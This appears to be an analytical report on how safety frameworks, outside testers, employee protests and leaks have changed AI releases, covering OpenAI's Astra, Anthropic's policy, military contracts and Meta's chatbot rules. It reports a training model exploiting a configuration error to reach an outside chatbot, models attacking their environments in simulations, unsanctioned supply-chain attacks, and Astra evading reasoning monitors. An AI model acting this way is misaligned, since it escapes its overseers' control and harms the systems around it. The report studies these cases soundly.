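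The version of Astra that customers got was more restricted than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When OpenAI tested the models with prohibited cyber requests written to get round their safety training, Astra refused 91.5 per cent and Sol refused 59 per cent. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* that Astra still complied with the other 8.5 per cent, which OpenAI relies on further filters and account checks to catch. Only a small group of testers, including the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, got the full cyber capabilities at launch. OpenAI planned to widen access later through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defensive security work. The limits came at a financial cost to OpenAI, which was counting on defensive cybersecurity as an important source of revenue.

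The threshold both delayed and changed the release. A spokesperson told reporters that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks". OpenAI had never announced a date, so outsiders can't measure the delay exactly, but 27 days passed between the first warning about the threshold and the launch.

### Was it the threshold or the break-in?

The same spokesperson said the delay occurred because everything had stopped after the Hugging Face break-in and OpenAI had then taken extra time to make the launch safe. In August, the company had told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune (2026). Both statements could be true, because the break-in explains the two-week training pause and the threshold explains much of what followed. OpenAI announced new limits on Astra the day after it decided that it could not rule out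 Critical. Those limits applied during development, as the framework requires at Critical but not at High.

OpenAI did not stop all work on Astra, however. It paused only the jobs that fell short of its new security requirements, and smaller-scale training continued. Fortune describes the framework as a commitment to pause development at the Critical threshold. Whether the partial pause met that commitment depends on how the commitment is interpreted, which OpenAI decided for itself.

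On 20 September a model in training exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated and added protections, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), an article in a Japanese newspaper. No new capability threshold was involved. This was the second time in three months that OpenAI had stopped training because something had gone wrong. The July break-in would therefore probably have delayed Astra somewhat even if the company had never written a framework.

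The framework probably added a public label with consequences. Once OpenAI had said that Astra might be Critical, it could hardly release the model without explaining what had changed. A company without a published threshold could have fixed its test environment after the break-in and then launched Astra with the same cyber access as the previous model.

The September incident also shows how far practice can differ from written procedure. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. In September the monitoring system detected the model's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the job ran for another two and a half hours. If this counted as a top-priority alert, staff missed the deadline by about two hours. OpenAI has since built a central control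 that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

### Anthropic's safeguards and the release of Claude Mythos

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It sorted safeguards into "AI Safety Levels", with stricter ones for more capable models. In May 2025 the company applied the third level, ASL-3, to its most capable models. Those safeguards are mainly meant to stop people with modest resources from using a model to make chemical or biological weapons. To meet the standard, Anthropic built classifiers, which are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material.

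Anthropic (2026) says the policy pushed it to develop these classifiers. Anthropic isn't a neutral judge of its own policy, but the details are consistent with its claim. It had published the requirement in advance, and the classifiers addressed the danger described there. It also acted before it was certain that a model had crossed the threshold. The effect was *changed*, and it has lasted, since Anthropic has kept the ASL-3 protections in every later version of the policy that outsiders have examined in detail.

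It is harder to tell whether Anthropic would have built the classifiers anyway. Some competitors added similar ones, and in June 2025 OpenAI described stronger safeguards as its models neared the High threshold for biology. Anthropic sees these moves as the "race to the top" it had hoped to start by publishing a framework. The companies may also have been responding separately to similar improvements in their models.

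In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos, a model with exceptional cyber skills, to selected users. In June it released a safer version, which Dianne Penn, a head of product management at the company, called "deliberately more conservative". Everyone else therefore had to wait until at least June, and then got a model with more safeguards. The release was both *delayed* and *changed*, as it was for Astra.

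Anthropic seems to have held back its Mythos model even though no written threshold required it to. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, reports that the version of the policy that took effect in February 2026 didn't mention cyber operations. Earlier versions had listed them only as something to assess. If managers can restrict a model for reasons their framework doesn't mention, some of the credit given to frameworks belongs to the managers' judgement, or to their fear of being blamed for a disaster. The lack of a threshold is also a reason not to rely on judgement alone, because different managers might have released Mythos to everyone without breaking any published promise.

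Holding Mythos back did not keep its abilities rare for long. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, had found Mythos's attack capability unprecedented. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 later became the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated attacks from start to finish. An executive quoted by Computing cited an AISI estimate that such capabilities were doubling every four months. At that pace, Astra's delay of about four weeks was about a quarter of the time capabilities take to double. The delay may have been long enough to fix some flaws and strengthen a filter, but not to give others much time to prepare.

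Stricter models can also push people towards other products. Hugging Face had an urgent and legitimate need when it tried to use Anthropic's models to fight off the July break-in. The models refused to help, so the company turned to a Chinese open-source model. An attacker who is refused can do the same, although a weaker model may be less useful.

### The promise to pause

Besides safeguards, the levels in Anthropic's original Responsible Scaling Policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, as PC Gamer quotes it. Version 3.0 removed that promise on 24 February 2026. Two months earlier, METR had counted Anthropic among the eight companies with conditions for halting development.

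The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its ASL-3 protections, but stronger security, designed to stop a hostile government from stealing a model's weights, is now only a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also promised to publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it can miss without breaking a commitment, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months.

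Anthropic's main argument is that if one developer pauses to build safeguards while others carry on without them, the careful developer falls behind and the less careful ones set the pace. Anthropic concludes in its policy that this could produce "a world that is less safe". It would also lose some of its ability to do safety research on the most capable models. According to Semafor, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense when "competitors are blazing ahead".

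The company had other reasons too. It had expected tests to show clearly when a model crossed a threshold, but the results were often inconclusive. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that they were safe, but passing didn't show that they were dangerous. Laboratory studies took so long that better models were available before the results came in. A threshold that triggers an expensive pause also gives a company a motive to decide that its model hasn't reached it.

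Anthropic's promise was weaker than it sounded. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let the company relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent ones. They still fault Anthropic for leaving people with the impression that the promise was binding. Many outsiders concluded that the company had broken its word. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some treated all such promises by AI companies as worthless.

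Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but they don't think it justifies everything Anthropic did. They argue that because pausing would set a company back, it would give the public and governments believable evidence that the risks were serious, which could help bring about the joint action Anthropic says it wants. A report calling the risk unacceptable would be much less convincing if the company released the model anyway. They also argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should campaign harder for it. On balance, though, they came to prefer an honest statement of what the company would do to a promise it probably would not have kept.

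The argument for dropping the promise depends on the claim that having Anthropic among the leaders reduces danger by more than its own models add. That claim is very hard to check, and a company that simply wanted to keep competing would say the same thing. It could still be true, but the company's incentive to make it is a reason to want outside evidence.

Astra provided some evidence six months later. OpenAI slowed down on its own and still released a model that, by its account, surpassed Anthropic's best. It evidently kept its place among the leaders despite a pause of a few weeks. According to Axios, Anthropic said in August that a pause would not be necessary for its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed OpenAI's pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable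 safety standards, however long that takes.

The case does not test the kind of pause that worried Anthropic, which might last many months because nobody knows how to build the safeguards. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's view. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed safety standards that all developers would share. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises their reasoning that a company that holds back alone can lose ground to competitors. The leading developers had already signed a joint letter, "Pacing the Frontier".

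### Who decides that the rule has been met?

Under this kind of framework, the same company writes the threshold, tests the model, judges the safeguards and can change the rule. Each of these powers lets it avoid a costly delay without openly breaking a promise.

OpenAI changed its own thresholds in April 2025, when it rewrote its framework and stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk, according to *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). A model that is very good at manipulating voters can no longer trigger the framework's safeguards on that ground. The new version also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable protections, according to The Decoder. OpenAI's promise is therefore conditional, much as Anthropic's old one was.

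The standard for judging safeguards is looser still. The framework calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique published soon after the new version, objected that the framework didn't specify how much assurance the safeguards had to provide, and argued that without this the document "isn't much of a commitment". For Astra, OpenAI relies partly on monitors that read the model's written reasoning for signs of dangerous intent. On release day, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely to misbehave and that other layers of protection were in place. That may be a good argument, but the framework doesn't specify how much evasion would make the safeguards insufficient.

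The people who run the tests also depend on management. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, the month of the Hugging Face break-in. But OpenAI says the team remains, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*. Outsiders could not easily tell whether the group most closely associated with the framework still existed.

A company can change its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions since 2023, five of them between 24 February and 8 July 2026. Frequent revision doesn't necessarily weaken the policy, because models change fast and rules that made sense for chatbots may be useless for agents that can break into other computers. But if the company can revise a promise every few weeks, managers have a way out just when the promise becomes expensive to keep.

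OpenAI is now revising its own framework. On 18 August, while Astra was still held back, it said it would "evolve" the document, most of which, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), dates from 2023. The timing looks bad because a model was approaching the highest threshold for the first time. In this case the old rule stayed in force, and OpenAI applied it two weeks later when it designated Astra as Critical.

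It is still unclear what will replace the old rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in late September, said that developers should have to document the safety of a large training run before continuing it, and that the company was working on a framework to make this a rule. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the protections OpenAI now uses in research, internal use and public release. A model must pass a safety review before moving to the next stage. But OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the Preparedness Framework by early December. The shared standards that Altman and Brockman proposed at the end of November also do not specify an exact threshold. The first check under those standards would be on how well people can monitor a model, and Astra did worse on this than its predecessor.

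California has begun to limit this freedom. Its Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish, and a watchdog group has already complained that OpenAI broke its own with GPT-5.3-Codex. But this duty could cover less than it seems to. OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May for its legal obligations, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond them. Anthropic also keeps a separate compliance document. A company that fears being held to its most ambitious promises has a reason to put them in a document the law doesn't cover.

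### What outside testing adds

Outside testers can check at least two of the company's judgements: how dangerous a model is and how well its safeguards work. They largely agreed with OpenAI about the danger. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular tested the model on attacks against real software and hardware. Astra solved 39 per cent of the hard challenges, against 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, though neither solved any in the most difficult group. Those results don't suggest that OpenAI understated Astra's abilities to avoid the Critical label. If anything, OpenAI could have used the unsolved challenges as an excuse to rate the model only High.

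Outside evidence about the model's behaviour is less favourable to OpenAI. The company had called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to act as its developers intended. To test this, it built a simulation based on the Hugging Face break-in, gave models very hard tasks and watched whether they attacked the surrounding systems instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to in 56 per cent of the tests, and Astra never did. But AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software or services that the real target depends on, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

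The two results don't necessarily contradict each other, because the simulations differed. Astra may have learned to avoid the misconduct that had embarrassed OpenAI in July without learning to avoid similar misconduct elsewhere. *Saving Face* raised the same worry about audits of facial recognition. A company that designs its own test after an accident is likely to test for that accident. An outside body with different tests has a better chance of finding what the company missed, which is probably AISI's most useful contribution.

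AISI's tests also have limits. They measure simulated attacks rather than actual harm, and a model may behave differently when it faces real systems and the full set of safeguards. The testing can also be risky. AISI has reported unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during one of its cyber exercises, which covered seven models and 122 runs, and has since tightened its security.

AISI has no power to hold a model back. It published its finding about supply-chain attacks on 28 September, 25 days after Astra went on sale.

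## When has employee protest changed what a company sells?

A company's employees, unlike an outside tester such as AISI, can withhold their work, and they have sometimes used that power to oppose a sale. Most of these disputes have been about military customers.

### What staff can threaten

Engineers who resign take with them knowledge that a replacement may need months to acquire. Those who stay can refuse a particular task. In 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build an "air gap", a feature that isolates computers from outside networks, and managers postponed it. Google needed the feature for sensitive government work. Staff can also draw customers and the press into a dispute, which can discourage recruits.

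These threats have little effect if the company can easily replace the people making them. They are also less effective when a rival is ready to take the work, because managers can then argue that refusing it would cost money without protecting anyone.

OpenAI's staff were in an exceptionally strong position in November 2023. On the 17th the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within three days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Without those employees, OpenAI would have had almost nobody able to run or improve its models. The board gave way, Altman returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him lost their seats.

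Many of the employees also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so their signatures are weak evidence of what they thought of the board's concerns. The revolt didn't restrain any product. If anything, it made restraint less likely, because the staff defeated the one body that could overrule the chief executive on safety grounds.

### Project Maven

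The US Department of Defense started Project Maven in 2017 to have software identify objects in drone video. Google supplied some of the AI, and many of its employees learned of this only in early 2018. About 4,000 of them signed a petition against the work and at least 12 resigned, according to The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work*. In early June, Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract, which expired in March 2019. Google then published AI principles in which it pledged not to build weapons or surveillance tools that violate international norms. The pledge still allowed other military work, such as cybersecurity.

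The evidence that the protest caused Google to give way is better than the evidence for most other methods of limiting harm. Google gave way about two months after the petition became public, and Greene reportedly told employees that the backlash had been terrible for the company.

Clarifai, a small AI company in New York, also worked on Maven. Maldonado (2019), in *At Amazon, Google, and More, Big Tech Employees Are Speaking Out*, reports that employee Liz O'Sullivan wrote to its chief executive that January on behalf of a group of colleagues to ask whether their work would end up in weapons. The chief executive later told a meeting that Clarifai would probably supply technology for autonomous weapons. O'Sullivan quit the next day, and the company stayed on Maven. Clarifai's protest was far smaller than Google's, but the company probably also needed the contract more, so comparing the two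 can't show how much the size of a protest matters.

Google could afford to give in. The contract was worth a few million dollars. Leaked emails showed that executives hoped it would grow to $250 million a year, but Google's parent company already took in more than $100 billion annually.

The grade is *stopped* for Google but *delayed* at most for the world. The protesters, who feared that AI could help kill people on the battlefield, kept Google out of Maven, but Palantir, a data-analysis company with close ties to the military, took over the work. The Pentagon has since made Maven a core system with funding for several years. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s Feud With Pentagon Mushrooms Into Broader Battle* (2026) judges that the rupture with Google set back the Pentagon's development of military AI, though it doesn't estimate by how long.

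Google's restraint did not last either. In December 2022, Google won a share of a $9 billion military cloud contract alongside Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle. In February 2025, it removed the pledge on weapons and surveillance from its principles after six years and eight months. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, justified the change in a blog post he co-wrote, citing global competition for leadership in AI. By then the protests had died down and the military market had grown, which fits the view that Google had adopted the pledge under pressure.

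### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In 2024 some Microsoft employees began campaigning against the company's sales to the Israeli military. Their group, No Azure for Apartheid, is named after Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. In May 2025 Microsoft said that reviews had found no evidence that its technology had been used to harm people in Gaza.

On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, with the Israeli-Palestinian outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft hired outside lawyers to investigate. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that the company had cut off some cloud storage and AI services to a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

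The press reports probably did more than the protests. More than a year of campaigning had led only to reviews that cleared the company, but Microsoft acted seven weeks after the article. Smith credited the Guardian. He explained that its reporters had learned things from their sources that Microsoft could not look up, because the company's privacy commitments kept it from reading the customer's files. Microsoft already prohibited using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, so managers had a rule to apply once they had the evidence.

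The staff's contribution is harder to isolate. In the weeks between the article and the withdrawal, protesters set up an encampment at Microsoft's headquarters and occupied Smith's office, which must have made it harder for Microsoft to drop the matter. Microsoft fired four employees over these actions in late August, a month before it met part of their demands. It had fired two others in October 2024 after a vigil for Palestinians killed in Gaza. Firing protesters may well discourage later protests, even when the company concedes the point.

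The grade is *changed* because Microsoft withdrew particular services from one unit but kept the rest of its business with the Israeli military. The surveillance could continue elsewhere. The Guardian reported that, within days of the article, the unit had moved its data out of Microsoft's Dutch data centre and planned to store it with Amazon.

Google and Amazon had faced similar protests over Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion agreement from 2021 to provide cloud services to the Israeli government. Google fired dozens of employees after sit-ins in April 2024 and kept the contract. Breese (2026), in *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza*, points out that the terms prohibited both companies from shutting down their services or denying them to particular government bodies. Google therefore could not withhold services under the contract, as Microsoft later did under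 its own. Employees who oppose such a contract have a much better chance of success before the company signs it.

### Anthropic's refusal

In early 2026 Anthropic's managers held to limits on the use of its model, Claude, that the US government wanted removed. Defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon told Anthropic in autumn 2025 that it would have to allow "all lawful uses" to get Claude onto a new military platform. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough to run weapons without human control, and that surveillance law did not account for what AI made possible.

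The bans existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing the bans, but the department cared enough about them to demand their removal.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a "supply chain risk", a label that lets the department exclude suppliers who might compromise its systems, or use emergency powers to force it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In March Hegseth formally designated it a risk under two laws.

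Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, and struck down one designation along with the wider bans. She noted that the government had kept negotiating with Anthropic after calling it a threat, and was discussing how to use its Mythos model in sensitive work. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

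On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two to one. The law behind it covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that the majority saw no need for a bad motive and considered it enough that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought Congress had meant deceptive acts like sabotage, not restrictions that a supplier states openly. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

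On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the case was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

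Anthropic has kept both bans so far, but it says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). It's not clear that the refusal has prevented any surveillance or autonomous killing. The Pentagon had other suppliers within hours, and by 1 May it had announced agreements with eight companies for AI on classified networks, as EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports.

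Employees at other companies had tried to prevent this. About 800 people at Google and 100 at OpenAI signed a letter that February urging their companies to refuse the same demands. A coalition of worker groups at Google, Amazon and Microsoft published a similar appeal on the day of Hegseth's deadline. None of the other developers held to the same two bans. If they had, the Pentagon would have had to accept the bans or use weaker models.

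### The changes to OpenAI's contract

OpenAI signed an agreement with the Pentagon hours after the government blacklisted Anthropic. It had publicly supported Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, and it said its own contract ruled out both. Critics soon noticed that the contract allowed all lawful uses, which include a good deal of surveillance. For example, agencies can buy Americans' location records and other personal data from brokers without a warrant, and AI can combine these into a detailed picture of someone's life.

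*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) describes a backlash against OpenAI that included dissent among its staff, a customer boycott of ChatGPT and the resignation of at least one senior employee. Altman apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic", and said the company would renegotiate parts of it.

Altman published the new wording within days. Under it, the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's systems for domestic surveillance of Americans, including surveillance using personal data bought from brokers. Altman also said the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, could not use the systems without a further change to the contract. The announced changes did not strengthen the clause on autonomous weapons, which restricted such weapons only where law or policy already required human control.

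The change to the contract was substantive because it addressed the purchase of commercial data, the main gap that critics had found. However, the word "intentionally" leaves room for argument, and OpenAI has published only part of the agreement, so other clauses may weaken the promise. The speed of the change suggests that pressure caused it, but does not show whose, because staff were objecting while customers were cancelling subscriptions. Both groups could measure OpenAI against Anthropic's example.

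### Google's classified deal

Google was negotiating a similar contract that spring. On 27 April more than 580 employees, including over 20 directors and vice presidents, wrote to chief executive Sundar Pichai asking him to refuse all classified work. They argued that Google could not monitor its Gemini models on networks cut off from the internet, so it would have to trust the Pentagon to respect any limits. Quartz's *600 Google employees are urging CEO Sundar Pichai to block classified Pentagon* (2026) reports that they also wanted Google to disclose its existing military contracts and set up a permanent ethics board with employee members.

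Google signed the agreement anyway, and the news came out that same week. By 4 May the letter had about 1,000 signatures. The contract allows "any lawful purpose". It states that Gemini should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but legal experts told Nolan that this wording doesn't bind the Pentagon. One of them, Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI, added that if the government asks, Google must remove technical safeguards that prevent a lawful use. He considered the terms weaker than OpenAI's.

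Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, had spent two months trying to prevent the deal. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, he recounts lobbying Jeff Dean, the company's chief scientist, and drafting limits for government contracts. He says Google never evaluated his proposal. Dean signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, but Google still accepted the kind of terms that Anthropic had rejected.

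In June a Google director resigned over the military contracts, and in July Turner published his reasons for leaving. Two more DeepMind employees, the researcher Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori, left in October. *我为自己的工作感到羞耻* (王, 2026), a Chinese article relaying the BBC's interviews with them, quotes Kirsch as saying that Google seemed to have no power to veto how the Pentagon used its AI. Google replied that it reviews such contracts against its AI principles and gives staff safe ways to raise concerns. Breese reports that Liguori's public challenge helped force Google to back down on gagging former staff. But there is no sign that it changed the military contract.

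The 2026 protest failed where the 2018 one succeeded partly because it was much smaller. It drew 1,000 signatures, compared with 4,000 in 2018. Google's parent company also grew from about 85,000 employees in early 2018 to roughly 190,000 now, so the share who signed fell from nearly 5 per cent to about half of 1 per cent.

Fewer may have signed because Google had made it harder to organise. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that the company had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. A DeepMind researcher said many colleagues didn't know about the contract and some hadn't heard of the letter. Fear probably also kept some people from signing. A third of the original signatories withheld their names, and Liguori told the BBC that people worried about their careers.

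Both of Nolan's sources also pointed to layoffs and automation, which leave employees with less bargaining power. This explanation is plausible for ordinary software engineers but weaker for DeepMind's senior researchers, who are still hard to replace. Google kept the contract even though several of them left.

The competition had also changed. In 2018 Google could drop Maven without any of its main rivals gaining much. By May 2026 OpenAI, Amazon, Microsoft and others had agreed to similar terms, so Google's managers could say that refusing would just send the work to a competitor. They had also just seen the government try to cut Anthropic off from every federal agency and military contractor. Far more money was involved too. The Next Web puts the classified AI market at tens of billions of dollars.

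The product made refusal harder. Engineers could decline to work on Maven because it was a separate project, but the Pentagon now buys Gemini, a general-purpose model that many Google employees help build for other reasons. Biddle (2026), in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, reports that Liguori worked on routing electricity more efficiently. She stopped working the day after Google announced the deal, using up her sick leave and holiday, but she had no military task to refuse.

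So many conditions changed between 2018 and 2026 that nobody can say how much each contributed. OpenAI is a closer comparison because it signed a similar contract with the same customer only two months before Google. OpenAI improved its terms after a public boycott. Google faced much less public anger and conceded nothing, although it had lost several senior people by the autumn. This suggests that OpenAI's staff succeeded partly because customers were angry too. Similarly, Amazon's employees got what they wanted on police facial recognition only after mass protests.

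### Who should decide?

Executives who overrule staff objections to military work have a serious argument. Voters can remove a government that misuses its weapons, but they have no say over Google's engineers. Trump and Hegseth made this argument crudely when they attacked Anthropic, yet Amodei accepted the basic point, writing that Hegseth's department, "not private companies, makes military decisions". In 2018 defence officials also accused Google of inconsistency for turning away from its own country's military while continuing to work in China.

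Commanders also need to know that their software will work during an operation. The appeals court's majority took seriously the danger that an over-restricted model might shut down at the wrong moment. Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic, said its leaders had suggested that the department call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. If that is accurate, that arrangement would have given a private company a say in urgent military decisions, which is hard to defend.

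The argument is much weaker against a company that states in advance what it won't sell. Hegseth himself said he had many other suppliers to choose from. A refusal becomes something like a veto only if every capable supplier also refuses, and in 2026 nearly all of them signed. Employees who quit exercise even less power over the military, since they withdraw only their own labour.

"Any lawful use" also gives elected representatives less say than it seems to. Congress has not decided whether agencies may use AI to assemble profiles of Americans from purchased data, so in practice the executive branch decides. Some of the objections are technical, and engineers who know how a model fails have relevant expertise, whatever their politics. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who directed Project Maven, said in February that no large language model in its current form belonged in a fully autonomous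 lethal weapon.

Microsoft's case raises a different difficulty. The employees in Redmond had no democratic mandate. Israel's government is elected, but the Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank whose calls Unit 8200 recorded cannot vote for it, so they could not object to the surveillance through an election.

O'Sullivan, who had failed to persuade Clarifai, concluded in 2019 that legislation and regulation were the best way to bring about change. Reason's *AI Companies Learn the Word No* takes nearly the opposite view, arguing that limits set by companies are more flexible and easier to reverse than government rules, and come from people who understand the technology. But that flexibility also lets companies abandon their limits, as Google did with its weapons pledge.

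## What changes when insiders go public?

Google's employees failed to stop a military contract in 2026 partly because so few of them signed the letter against it. An insider can disclose a company's documents alone, but needs customers, prosecutors or legislators to penalize the company for the harm.

### How a disclosure works

The insider first needs proof, because a company can easily deny a complaint made without documents. Staff on one team rarely see another team's files, and people who have left may have signed agreements not to talk. The insider must then decide whom to tell. A journalist can publish within weeks but can't force a company to answer, and may be unable to confirm the material. A regulator can demand records, but only within its legal powers, and an inquiry can take years.

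Publication achieves little unless it angers enough people or exposes the company to legal risk. Even then, the company decides how to respond, and the easiest response is often to correct only what the story quoted.

### Meta's rules for chatbots

Meta released AI companions in early 2024 over the objections of some of its safety staff. That January Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote that letting adults create romantic characters under 18 was not "advisable or defensible". In March another employee wrote that staff had pushed hard to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that managers had refused, citing a decision by the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. These messages became public only two years later, in a court filing described in *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, a Reuters report carried by DZRH News (2026).

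Outside pressure had not resolved the problem either. US Senator Edward Markey wrote to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in September 2023, but in April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that the bots would engage in sexual role-play with users of any age.

On 14 August 2025 Reuters published details of an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's chatbots. The rules permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. One sample answer, marked acceptable, praised the body of a shirtless eight-year-old. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules, according to Dawn's reprint of the story, *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025).

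Meta confirmed that the document was genuine and said it had removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children after Reuters sent questions earlier that month, before the public had seen the document. This is unusually good evidence that the questions caused the removal, because Meta itself linked the two. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, called the passages erroneous and inconsistent with company policy, but several departments had approved them.

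The correction was narrow, and Stone said that Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had raised. The rules had also let a chatbot argue that Black people are less intelligent than white people, or write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer. Meta declined to release the revised rules, so outsiders could not check what remained. Changing the rules also does not by itself change how a chatbot behaves, and Stone admitted that Meta had inconsistently enforced its rules on conversations with minors.

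Politicians reacted quickly. The day after publication, Hawley (2025), the Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on crime, opened an investigation. He demanded, by 19 September, every draft of the rules and records of who had changed them and why. On 25 August, 44 state attorneys general warned Meta and 12 other AI companies that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children.

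The Journal had described much the same behaviour in April, so the document's main contribution was probably proof of intent. A company can blame a shocking conversation on a model's unpredictability, but not a rule its lawyers approved. Jonathan Skrmetti, who led the coalition, drew this distinction in the Tennessee Attorney General's *Attorney General Skrmetti Leads 44 States in Demanding Companies End Predatory AI* (2025), saying that a company can fix an algorithm that goes astray, but that adopting guidelines which "affirmatively authorize grooming" is another matter.

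On 29 August Meta announced that it was training its chatbots not to flirt with teenagers or discuss self-harm and suicide with them, according to Reuters' *Meta to add new AI safeguards after teen safety concerns* (2025). It also blocked teenagers from using some characters, including "Step Mom" and "Russian Girl", but kept those meant for education and creativity available. A spokesperson conceded that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate and called the new limits "interim changes", according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens about self-harm* (2025).

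### Have the limits on teenagers lasted?

Meta's limits on teenagers' use of AI characters became stricter. In October 2025, Instagram head Adam Mosseri and Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, announced in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (Mosseri and Wang, 2025) that parents would be able to turn off their children's one-to-one chats with AI characters. The company was now promising roughly what its safety staff had asked for 19 months earlier. On 23 January 2026, Meta said it would suspend teenagers' access to AI characters worldwide until it had built a new version. The suspension also covered users who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's software judged to be teenagers.

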